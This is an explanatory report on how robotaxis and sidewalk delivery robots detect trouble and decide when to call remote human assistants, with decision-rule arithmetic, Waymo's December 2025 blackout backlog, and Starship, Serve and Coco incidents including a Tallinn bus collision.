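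The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new scene and the calibration scenes were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption fails when the road changes. Suppose a company calibrates its detector on closures marked with tall cones, and road crews then switch to low barriers that receive lower scores. The detector might miss 30% of closures (an invented number), while the company's calculation still gives 5%. Changing the software can have the same effect. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the guarantee may fail after a change in control policy, because a vehicle that behaves differently encounters different situations. A robotaxi company would therefore have to check its calibration after every major update.

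*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two ways to relax the assumption. Robust conformal prediction allows for a change in conditions up to a size chosen in advance. Adaptive conformal prediction allows for any change, with a slightly weaker guarantee, by correcting itself as errors come in. Correcting errors this way is practical when the software predicts where a vehicle will be in one second, because it can soon check the prediction. It is harder when the software fails to request help, since the company may not learn of the error until a passenger or the police report it.

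Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to each scene separately and doesn't rule out many misses at once. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee should therefore reassure a single driver more than a company with a large fleet, although they found little correlation between failures in two driving datasets. It would be unwise to assume that misses are independent when robotaxis with identical software meet the same closure, as may have happened with Waymo's cars in the Bay Area.

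### Why most alarms are false

As with changes to the map, dangerous scenes are so rare that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of dangerous scenes and flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million scenes, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are ordinary. The detector raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

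99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

or about 1%. Catching the last dangerous scene would hardly change this. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share to about 50%.

The published detectors are further from this than their accuracy suggests. The next table applies their test results to the same million scenes. The comparison is rough because the tests used different material and none used a random sample of ordinary driving.

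| Detector | Dangerous scenes caught | Ordinary scenes flagged | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99% | 1% | About 100 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 91% | 3% | About 350 |
| Sinha and colleagues, best fast detector | 95% | 5% | About 530 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | About 1,550 |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77% | 47% | About 6,000 |

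A second stage that checks each alarm can remove most of the false ones. In one test by Sinha and colleagues, which used written descriptions of scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 confirmed 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless ones as dangerous. If a second stage performed as well on the alarms from the worked example, it would leave 88 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, raising the share that are correct from 1% to 8%.

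Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms in a row before acting. This removes brief false alarms, such as one caused by a reflection in a single frame, but not persistent ones, because a street that is new to the detector can keep triggering alarms along its whole length.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If it only slows slightly and checks again, 100 false alarms for each correct one may be tolerable. If every alarm sends a request to remote assistants, false alarms add to their work and delay the traffic behind the car.

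### What the operators have confirmed

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey named a detector from any of these families, or gave a miss rate or a false alarm rate. The triggers in their letters are general enough to fit several designs. Nuro's mention of uncertainty suggests that its software measures confidence in some way, while the novel situations Motional mentions could be scenes with a high novelty score or ones in which the planner finds no acceptable path. Low confidence in the plan can't be Waymo's only trigger, since its cars also request help when they could confidently proceed.

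BMW supplied data for Kuhn and colleagues' research, but the data came from development vehicles with a driver on board. The results don't show that BMW or any robotaxi company uses the method on the road.

Robotaxis probably combine several of these methods, since each misses scenes that another can detect, and consistency checks between sensors take little computation. Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, a large share of alarms are likely to be false, so it's unlikely that any company requests human help after every alarm. More plausibly, an alarm makes the car slow down or run a second check, and the car contacts a human only if the uncertainty remains.

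## How readily should a vehicle ask, and what happens when many ask at once?

A vehicle would keep stopping in traffic if it requested help with every doubtful scene, but if it hardly ever asked, it would make mistakes a human could have prevented. The right balance depends partly on how long an answer takes, which at Waymo is normally seconds. But during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that remote assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply.

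### A rule for asking

A simple rule compares the cost of acting alone with the cost of asking. It uses four quantities:

- p, the chance that the vehicle's own choice is wrong
- q, the chance that the choice is still wrong after a human has answered
- L, the loss from an error
- c, the cost of asking and waiting.

If the vehicle acts alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, its expected loss is qL plus the cost c. It should therefore ask when

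(p − q)L > c

Suppose p is 0.02, q is 0.005 and L is 1,000 (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). An answer then reduces the expected loss by 0.015 × 1,000, or 15. Asking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of 5, but not if it adds 20.

Solving for p gives a threshold of q + c/L. At a cost of 5, the car should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1%, and at a cost of 20, only when it is above 2.5%. So the same car in the same scene may be right to ask on a quiet afternoon but not on a busy evening. If an error could mean hitting a child beside a school bus and L is 10,000, an answer is worth 150 and the car should ask at either cost. But if the human is as likely to be wrong as the car, the car should not ask, however large the possible loss.

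The rule only works if the estimate of p is realistic. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, applied a similar rule to a simulated robot arm that had failed at a task and could either act on its own diagnosis or ask a human. A wrong repair carried ten times the penalty of a retry, a question carried three times that of a retry, and the human answered correctly 80% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is more than 41% likely to be wrong. That threshold falls to 18% if a question carries the same penalty as one retry and rises to 76% if it carries the penalty of six retries, while at ten the robot should never ask.

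The vision-language models they tested didn't follow the rule. The models asked about as often even when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence was generally unrelated to whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend instead on measured accuracy and stated costs. A robotaxi company could do this by estimating p from how often its software had been wrong in similar scenes, and q from its records of wrong answers.

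*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) leaves more of this to training. Its model learns to predict how well a robot will do if it continues alone and if it gets human help, and uses both predictions to learn when to ask.

### How a queue raises the cost

Suppose ten remote assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 minutes before an assistant opens it.

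This delay raises c for every vehicle that asks. Suppose c is 4 units for the request itself, plus 2 for each minute the car waits. The next table applies the earlier rule to cars for which an answer is worth 15 units.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Minutes until a new request gets an answer | Cost of asking, c | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
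| 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 15 | Break-even |
| 15 | 150 | 8 | 20 | No |
| 30 | 300 | 15.5 | 35 | No |

A car that can't take the queue into account will keep asking for help long after it stops being worthwhile. The backlog also lasts longer than the surge. If, after half an hour, requests fell to ten a minute, the assistants would need another half-hour to catch up.

Asking can still be worthwhile when the assistants are busy, because whatever caused the surge may also have made driving harder. If p rises to 0.06, an answer is worth 55, and asking is worthwhile even after half an hour. Waiting is also less of a problem for a parked car, which blocks nobody, so a minute might cost 0.2 instead of 2. A wait of 15.5 minutes would then bring the total cost to about 7, and asking would still be worthwhile. The worst case is a car that asks only after it has reached the junction, where it has nowhere to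 park.

Stopped cars also create more requests. A car waiting at a junction blocks the one behind it, whose software may decide it is stuck and send a request too. If every ten waiting cars cause three more to send requests, and those cause further requests at the same rate, the original 30 requests a minute become 30/(1 − 0.3), or about 43. The queue then grows by 23 a minute instead of ten.

This feedback can keep a backlog going after its cause has ended. The ten assistants can normally handle 15 requests a minute comfortably. But if a short surge has left many cars standing in the road, those 15 requests grow to about 21 a minute, slightly more than the assistants can answer.

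Each request delays those behind it, even if the waiting car isn't blocking the road. In the example, each request takes three seconds of the team's time, so if 400 more arrive before the queue clears, it adds 20 minutes to their combined wait. That delay is a loss of 40 units for the other cars, more than the 15 units the asking car gains from the answer. If each car accounts only for its own gains and losses, the fleet will therefore ask too much during a surge.

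Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that when software agents share one human, whether an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty. They also prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately always gives the best order for answering them. Their policy, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cut costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. These agents handle jobs such as purchasing and don't physically block each other as cars can, so coordination should matter even more for cars.

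Average demand is a poor guide to the size of such a surge. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But an emergency in one large area could produce 147,000 requests at once. Daw, Hampshire and Pender examined how the number of remote agents affects a support centre's reliability and the safety of its vehicles in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019).

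### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. According to Smart Cities Dive, PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation check, asking a remote assistant to verify that it is safe and appropriate to go. Three days after the blackout, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

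The cars had few problems at first. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had detected some dark signals as early as noon. It said it had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise well above their usual volume. Remote assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply.

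It is not entirely clear why the surge came two hours after the outage peaked. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors on 2 March 2026 that it resulted from a combination of the blackout lasting into the evening and the system's cautious approach to dark signals. It was also getting dark by 5 pm, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, though Waymo has not given this as a reason.

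Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to the depots in waves. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that after learning some cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except in areas still without power.

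### How many cars stopped, and for how long?

Waymo at first would not disclose how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets at a hearing before the commission on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it released figures showing that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

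That is nearly two long stops per car. Some accounts have reported the number of stops as the number of vehicles, including The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) and a summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

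More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars were parked out of the way. The figures don't show how many stops involved a confirmation check, since congestion also held cars up.

The 7,000 crossings offer limited reassurance, because a car that waited 20 minutes for an answer and then crossed safely would presumably count as a success. Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests its cars sent or how long assistants took to answer them, which would show how bad the backlog was. At the March hearing, the company also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

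SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six during all of the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one vehicle. Stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a public transport vehicle by 41, and emergency dispatchers spent long periods on hold with the company. SFMTA thinks its count is too low because its staff put running the service ahead of recording problems.

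Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Some people may have reported problems late, but the cars also still had to reach a kerb or a depot, often through more dark junctions where they might need another confirmation.

### Was it a failure of software or of management?

Koopman told reporters that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble (Fortune). He called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

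Waymo blames the scale of the outage, which it says caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. But it also concedes that it set up the confirmation checks during early deployment and had to adapt them to its current scale. In terms of the decision rule, Waymo chose a low threshold for asking when its fleet was small and answers came quickly. The checks worked in smaller outages, but the threshold evidently did not rise enough when c rose.

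Koopman is right that the cars seem to have done what Waymo designed them to do, but the design was part of the problem. A car that had asked for confirmation at a dark signal waited for an answer even when the queue was long. Waymo's cars resolve most of their other requests before a human replies, which takes those requests out of the queue, but the rule that a car must wait at dark signals apparently prevented this. More assistants would have helped, and so would software that parked the car or let it proceed alone when the expected wait became too long.

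Nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told supervisors that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return, also discussed at the hearing, had been too optimistic. This makes the delay easier to understand, but the growing queue was a warning regardless of those estimates. In the invented example, the queue would have reached 550 requests after 55 minutes, with a wait of nearly half an hour.

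In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, law professor Bryant Walker Smith offers a different explanation. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. If three cars are stuck in a line, for example, answering the third car's request first achieves nothing. Smith adds that poor management of the queue could cause spiralling delays, worse than a shortage of assistants alone would cause.

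Smith presents this as speculation, and also suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' suggestions. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overloaded queue but doesn't include how the company ordered its requests. Connection problems may also have contributed. In an early statement quoted in LightSource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*, a Waymo spokesperson partly blamed delayed confirmations on the outage's effect on "local connectivity". The company's later accounts mention only the backlog.

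The blackout also raises the question of which automation level these cars belong to. Smith writes that a car is arguably better classified as Level 3 than Level 4 if, while waiting for assistance, it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. He wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, because J3016 currently accepts a stop in the lane.

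### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Jain told the supervisors in March that during a regionwide outage, cars that encounter dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told them it had created a triage system to prioritise operational problems.

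The blackout marker changes p as well as the number of requests. A single dark signal is ambiguous, because the bulb may have failed or the camera may have missed the light. If the car knows that the whole district has lost power, it should expect dark signals. Suppose this reduces p from 0.02 to 0.008. An answer is then worth only 3 in the earlier example, so asking is no longer worthwhile even at the normal cost of 5.

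The marker also partly addresses Smith's point. Many cars had been asking essentially the same question, and Waymo can now answer it once for the whole area. But a shared answer can be wrong for many cars at once, and a car may need to know more than that the power is out to handle a dark junction. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that treats such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against their signals, so the cars still need a separate trigger for a person directing traffic.

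Waymo has since suspended service in other emergencies. It suspended Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later, it paused San Francisco service before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). This is closer to the early suspension Koopman had called for, although Waymo also had a specific reason to avoid floods, since its cars had driven into water.

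Suspending service early disrupts more people's travel as more come to depend on robotaxis. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026) that keeping robotaxis off the road during major events could work in the short term but not permanently, because people such as hospital technicians still have to get to work.

Other proposals would test the companies before an emergency. SFMTA wants state regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises with the city if the city requests them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises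 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. After the gridlock of 4 July 2026, Mayor Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, including proof that automated vehicles can handle large-scale incidents.

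## When do sidewalk delivery robots call a human?

A delivery robot waiting at the kerb usually blocks nobody, unlike a robotaxi at a dark junction. Waiting adds little to c, so under the rule (p − q)L > c the robot should call a human at much lower levels of uncertainty than a car should. The main cost is the operator's wages. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, an analyst's page, describes the paid human attention each trip needs as the business's bottleneck, because the margin on a delivery is thin.

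Most public information about when sidewalk delivery robots call a human comes from three companies. Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia, has about 3,000 robots in Europe and the United States. Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics both began in Los Angeles.

### What gets a sidewalk robot into difficulty

Sidewalks have no lanes, and people on them move in any direction. A robot also has to cross a road every hundred metres or so.

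| Situation | What the robot can do alone | When it may need a human |
|---|---|---|
| Road crossing | Wait for a long gap | Traffic never leaves one, or the signal is hard to read |
| Blocked pavement | Go round or turn back | The only way round is on the road |
| Missing kerb ramp | Use another mapped crossing | Roadworks have removed the ramp at the far side |
| Poor positioning | Stop and look for landmarks | Snow or scaffolding hides them |
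| Tampering | Stop or sound an alarm | Somebody lifts the robot or keeps blocking it |
| A person who needs the space | Reverse | The software does not detect that the robot is in the way |

In 2022 trials in US cities, cracked pavements, overgrown bushes and parked cars kept robots out of a key neighbourhood in Pittsburgh, and robots in Detroit struggled to cross a wide road, according to Feller (2023). A remote assistant can suggest a way round some obstacles, such as a bush, but others, such as a cracked pavement, may require a different route or no service at all.

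Companies can reduce surprises by sharing what each robot finds. Coco's robots record obstacles, such as fallen e-scooters and construction zones, to alert other robots. The company has also begun sending this data to a navigation app for blind people, Fortune (2026) reports. The new Coco 2 model uses a Niantic Spatial system to work out its location from camera images, according to TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic's Pokémon GO-Era Mapping* (2026).

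When a robot needs physical help, a passer-by can do more than a remote assistant, but the company then depends on people it doesn't pay. Starship says in *Robots 'in the wild'* (2022) that its robots occasionally fall off the kerb or get stuck in a tight space, and it invites passers-by to help. It also asks pedestrians to press the button at traffic lights if a robot is waiting. One robot stuck in the snow in Tallinn used its synthesised voice to ask an Estonian diplomat for help, and he freed it (Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*).

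### When stopping does harm

A Starship robot can stop in less than 30 centimetres, according to an early Robohub article by an adviser to the company. The adviser added that robots "don't mind pausing". These pauses may greatly bother the people around them, however.

The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship's robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a kerb ramp. The robots apparently waited in the ramp for a chance to cross, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. Unlike a pedestrian who can step over the kerb, a wheelchair user may have no other way out of the road.

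The robot was probably working as designed. It was waiting for a gap in the traffic, so a timer for stuck vehicles or a measure of the robot's uncertainty would not have prompted a request for help in time. The software would have needed a trigger based on the other person's difficulty, such as someone approaching the ramp from the road while the robot is on it. The robot should then reverse immediately, because even a remote assistant who answers within seconds is too slow for someone sitting in a traffic lane.

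Narrow pavements cause a similar conflict. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV studied a planned trial in Rotterdam, where Starship robots were to deliver pizzas for Domino's. In its report, *Advies praktijkproef*, van Petegem, van Nes and colleagues (2018) warned that a wheelchair or mobility scooter user might feel forced off a narrow pavement to get past a robot. They rated this as unlikely but potentially severe. The robot was 57 centimetres wide, so it would leave at most 63 centimetres of a 1.2-metre pavement, too little for many wheelchairs. Starship says its robots now reverse out of the way where there isn't room to pass easily.

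A group of robots can block a pavement even when a single robot would not. In Chicago, a cluster of Coco robots filled a pavement as they left their station to begin the day. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several of them reroute at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot's route may have been reasonable on its own, so this is a problem for whoever manages the fleet.

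On a road crossing, stopping is often worse than continuing. If a fault occurred, such as a lost connection, the Rotterdam robots were to park on the pavement, or finish crossing first if they were already on the road. Stopping on a railway crossing is more dangerous. A robot moving at 6 km/h needs almost eight seconds to clear 12 metres of track, and if a wheel catches on a rail, a remote assistant can't lift it off. A robot's request for help is therefore much more useful before it enters the tracks than once it is on them, and a robot stuck there should also prompt a call to the railway. *Delivery bots gone wild* (2026), an episode of a technology programme, lists robots hit by trains among that summer's viral mishaps.

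### How a robot decides to cross

Starship maps its delivery areas in advance, and its robots cross roads only at mapped points, which may be zebra crossings, traffic lights or unmarked crossings. According to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), the sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. If the software classifies the situation as unsafe, the robot waits. A robot that has already started crossing may reverse if a car appears.

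*Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017) explains that traffic lights are hard for a robot to read because the light is small in the image and nearby objects may have similar colours. Even a correctly read green light does not rule out a speeding car or an ambulance. The researchers therefore used examples labelled by people to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from laser and radar data whether crossing was safe. This approach also works at crossings without a signal, where the robot has only the traffic's behaviour to go by.

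Local rules can complicate the decision. The Guardian Nigeria's *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks* reports that an early Starship employee said the robots could not detect where cars may turn right on a red light. In some areas, Starship's robots now communicate directly with the traffic light system, so they should not need to press a button.

The robot also has to judge the gap. Let w be the width of the road, l the length of the robot, and v_r and v_c the speeds of the robot and an approaching car. The robot needs (w + l)/v_r seconds to clear the road. It can cross without making the car slow down only if the car is further away than

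d = (v_c / v_r)(w + l)

The Rotterdam robot was 0.7 metres long and had a top speed of 6 km/h. The table gives the smallest safe distance for that robot, with no margin for error.

| Width of road | Time to cross | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 metres | 4.6 seconds | 39 metres | 64 metres |
| 10 metres | 6.4 seconds | 54 metres | 89 metres |
| 14 metres | 8.8 seconds | 74 metres | 123 metres |

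With a detection range of 90 metres, the robot has just enough time to cross a 10-metre road with traffic at 50 km/h. On a 14-metre road, a car that was out of range when the robot set off could reach the crossing before the robot had left it. Parked cars shorten the range further, since the robot's body is only 57 centimetres tall. This limited range may help explain why wide roads are such a problem, and it is a reason to ask a human or choose a crossing with lights.

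But a remote operator looking through the robot's cameras has the same low viewpoint. Van Petegem and colleagues thought the speed and distance of approaching vehicles would be hard to estimate from video, even with extra sensor data, and harder still in darkness or rain. They put the chance that an operator would let the robot cross at an unsafe moment in their highest category. They advised giving permission only when no traffic was coming or when the traffic had stopped completely.

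Permission also goes out of date quickly. If a human takes five seconds to answer, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, which is most of the robot's detection range. The Dutch researchers therefore recommended that the robot keep checking for traffic after it receives permission. They also wanted it to announce a crossing well before reaching the kerb, so the operator could start watching and answer sooner.

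Another difficulty is that a polite driver may stop for a robot that is still waiting for permission, then lose patience and drive on just as the answer arrives. Starship tells drivers that they don't need to stop for its robots. A robot at a zebra crossing is unlikely to go even if a driver stops, because it detects the car (Starship's *What can we help you with?*).

### Starship's move away from permission

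In the Rotterdam plan, the robot drove itself along the pavement but stopped at the kerb before every crossing to request permission from an operator in Tallinn or Washington, D.C. It then crossed by itself. The operator could take control in other situations that the robot could not resolve, so the job combined remote assistance with remote driving. One operator was to monitor up to ten robots at a time.

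During the trial, a handler would also walk with each robot, ready to step in. Van Petegem and colleagues found no clear protocol for whether the handler or the operator should intervene when both could. They also pointed out that a trial with a handler beside the robot provides little evidence of how safe the robot would be without one, as planned for the last phase.

Starship's undated job advertisement for a *Remote Assistance Specialist* describes a less rigid arrangement. The company was "striving to be 99% autonomous" and passed difficult decisions to people in Tallinn who could solve "various social and traffic situations". This wording suggests that the robots asked for help selectively, with problems involving pedestrians as well as cars.

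By April 2026, Starship said its robots were making more than 125,000 crossings a day at Level 4 "without active human supervision", according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Humans evidently no longer approve every crossing. Starship has not published a list of the crossings, if any, that still need human approval.

Two of the company's own pages describe the remaining human role differently. *7 million deliveries and counting* describes remote assistants as "on standby" in case a robot calls, while *Who we are* describes a remote assistant who constantly monitors the robots. In Koopman's terms, the assistants are deciders on the first page and supervisors on the second. Perhaps monitoring means checking the status of many robots on a map, as it may at Zoox, or perhaps one of the pages is out of date.

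*Who we are* also gives a simple rule for crossings: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." The robot therefore waits by default when it is uncertain, and presumably requests help if the doubt persists. This rule works well at a quiet kerb, but not when the software misreads the scene with high confidence.

Most of the saving in staff time comes from ending continuous watching rather than from asking for help selectively. Watching 3,000 robots at the Rotterdam ratio of ten per person would take 300 people at once. If a person instead spent ten seconds approving each of 125,000 crossings, the total would be about 347 hours a day, or 43 eight-hour shifts. Approving every crossing would still be expensive at mealtimes, when requests arrive together, and each approval would make a robot wait at the kerb.

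### Serve's zones and Coco's drivers

Serve divides its territory by how much help its robots need. Soon after the company's first Level 4 delivery, its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that when a robot enters a Level 4 zone, remote video switches off and the robot continues without human oversight. At the time, the zones covered selected Los Angeles neighbourhoods, including Hollywood (All Global News' *Serve Robotics*).

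The robot's location therefore determines whether a human is watching, regardless of how its software assesses the scene. This rule is easy to apply and audit. But a street that was easy when Serve approved it can become difficult overnight, and with the video off, nobody will see this until the robot calls or someone complains. Robots in approved zones therefore still need reliable triggers for calling a human.

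Coco's robots, which first appeared in Los Angeles in 2020, had human pilots by default. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without deploying robots at scale. Coco instead built a piloted service that could earn money while its robots collected data to improve the autopilot.

When a pilot drives a robot remotely, the robot does not have to detect that it needs help, because the pilot is already steering or watching. As the autopilot takes over more of the trip, the pilot has to take back control at the right moments. In April 2025, Coco's pilots were monitoring the cameras and taking control in unpredictable places such as busy junctions and construction zones, according to *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025). Sacra puts the handover at under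 300 milliseconds, which covers the transfer of control but can't include the time the pilot needs to understand the scene.

Rash told Sacra he wanted each operator to manage several robots. Operators would work somewhat like air traffic controllers, stepping in for unusual cases and moving between robots, or even countries, when they were idle. Coco's robots would then have to ask for help much as Starship's do, and a robot's failure to recognise trouble would matter far more than when each had its own pilot.

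Coco Robotics (2026) announced this change in February with Coco 2, which it called a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". The new robot can also use streets and bike lanes, at up to 13 mph (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). At that speed it travels 29 metres in five seconds. Stopping to wait for an answer is also riskier in a bike lane than on a pavement, so Coco 2 loses some of the advantage sidewalk robots have over cars at the same time as it gives up its remote drivers.

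Kiwibot and Cartken, two other makers of delivery robots, have disclosed little about when their robots call a human.

### What does "99% autonomous" count?

Starship describes its robots as "99% autonomous" on its home page, *Leading the world in autonomous delivery*, but doesn't define the percentage there. Sacra treats it as a share of time, and treats Serve's equivalent target as a share of miles. It could also be a share of deliveries completed without any human contact, which would be much harder to achieve.

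Starship's totals let us compare these meanings. By April 2026, its robots had made ten million deliveries, travelled more than 22 million kilometres and crossed about 200 million roads. That is about 2.2 kilometres and 20 crossings per delivery, including any driving without an order on board.

The next table assumes a 10-metre crossing, a robot that moves at 6 km/h without pausing, and five seconds of a human's time per answer. For the share of deliveries, it also assumes one request in each delivery that involves a human.

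| If 1% with a human is a share of | Human involvement | Share of crossings that could involve a human | Crossings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven by a human | 22 metres per delivery | 11% | About 14,000 |
| Time | 13 seconds per delivery | 13% | About 16,500 |
| Deliveries | One request in 100 deliveries | 0.05% | About 60 |

A robot can therefore be 99% autonomous by distance even if a human drives it across two roads on every delivery. The figure can be higher still if the human only gives permission to cross. The Rotterdam robots were to drive every metre of their crossings themselves, so they could have reached 100% by distance while requesting permission at all 20.

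After passing four million deliveries, Starship reported that one robot had set a company record by making 24 deliveries in 16 hours without human intervention or oversight. If 99% of deliveries had needed no human, and deliveries were independent, a run of 24 would have succeeded 79% of the time and would hardly have been worth announcing. The record may also reflect how rarely one robot gets 24 orders in a day. Still, it suggests that Starship's 99% figure was not the share of deliveries completed without a human.

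The rate of requests per delivery or per crossing would show how often sidewalk robots need a remote human's help, but neither Starship nor Serve discloses it, according to *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* (Jaimin, 2026). Serve had 812 robots out on an average day at the time, so the rate affects labour costs as well as safety.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and the bus hit the robot. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents.

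Starship attributed the mistake to the evening lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. If so, the robot's software probably classified the signal as green, so the rule against crossing when in doubt did not apply. Press accounts do not establish whether a remote assistant was connected before the robot set off. Starship describes its normal crossings as unsupervised, so there may well have been nobody to overrule the software.

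The robot also has sensors for approaching traffic, which should easily detect a bus. But at a signalled crossing, vehicles often approach while pedestrians have a green light, because their drivers intend to stop. A robot that refused to cross whenever a vehicle was coming might never get across a busy road, so its software has to assume that drivers will brake. An incorrect green signal makes that assumption wrong too, so one error could have weakened both the signal check and the traffic check. A stricter traffic check, which waits until the nearest vehicle has visibly slowed down, would take a few seconds longer but would not depend on the colour of the light.

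Van Petegem and colleagues anticipated this type of accident in 2018. They expected a collision between a robot and a bus to do little direct damage, but warned that people might react unpredictably, for example by making an emergency stop. An emergency stop can injure passengers standing in a bus, even if the robot is light.

Accounts of what the robot did next conflict. The city's transport company said it left before the police arrived, and Futurism's *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (2026) reports that it continued on its delivery route. Starship said its data showed that the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. It is unclear whether a remote assistant directed that move. A collision is one of the clearest reasons for a robot to call a human, and a human who saw the bus and its passengers could have kept the robot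 at the scene. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that Andrei Novikov, a board member of the transport company, said the police would investigate why the robot drove away.

Starship has kept its robots away from the junction during its own investigation. Avoiding a crossing works when it is known to be bad, but a similar advertisement could stand beside another crossing. In an earlier collision in the city, in April 2020, a robot struck the wheel of a turning bus, and nobody was hurt.

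### Robots that kept moving after contact

Other incidents raise the question of whether contact with a person triggers a request for human help. Futurism reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that a robot pushed her to the ground and then rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If her account is correct, either the software did not register the first contact or it let the robot move again before she was safe. A robot that touches a person should stay still until a human has checked the scene, unless staying still would pin the person down.

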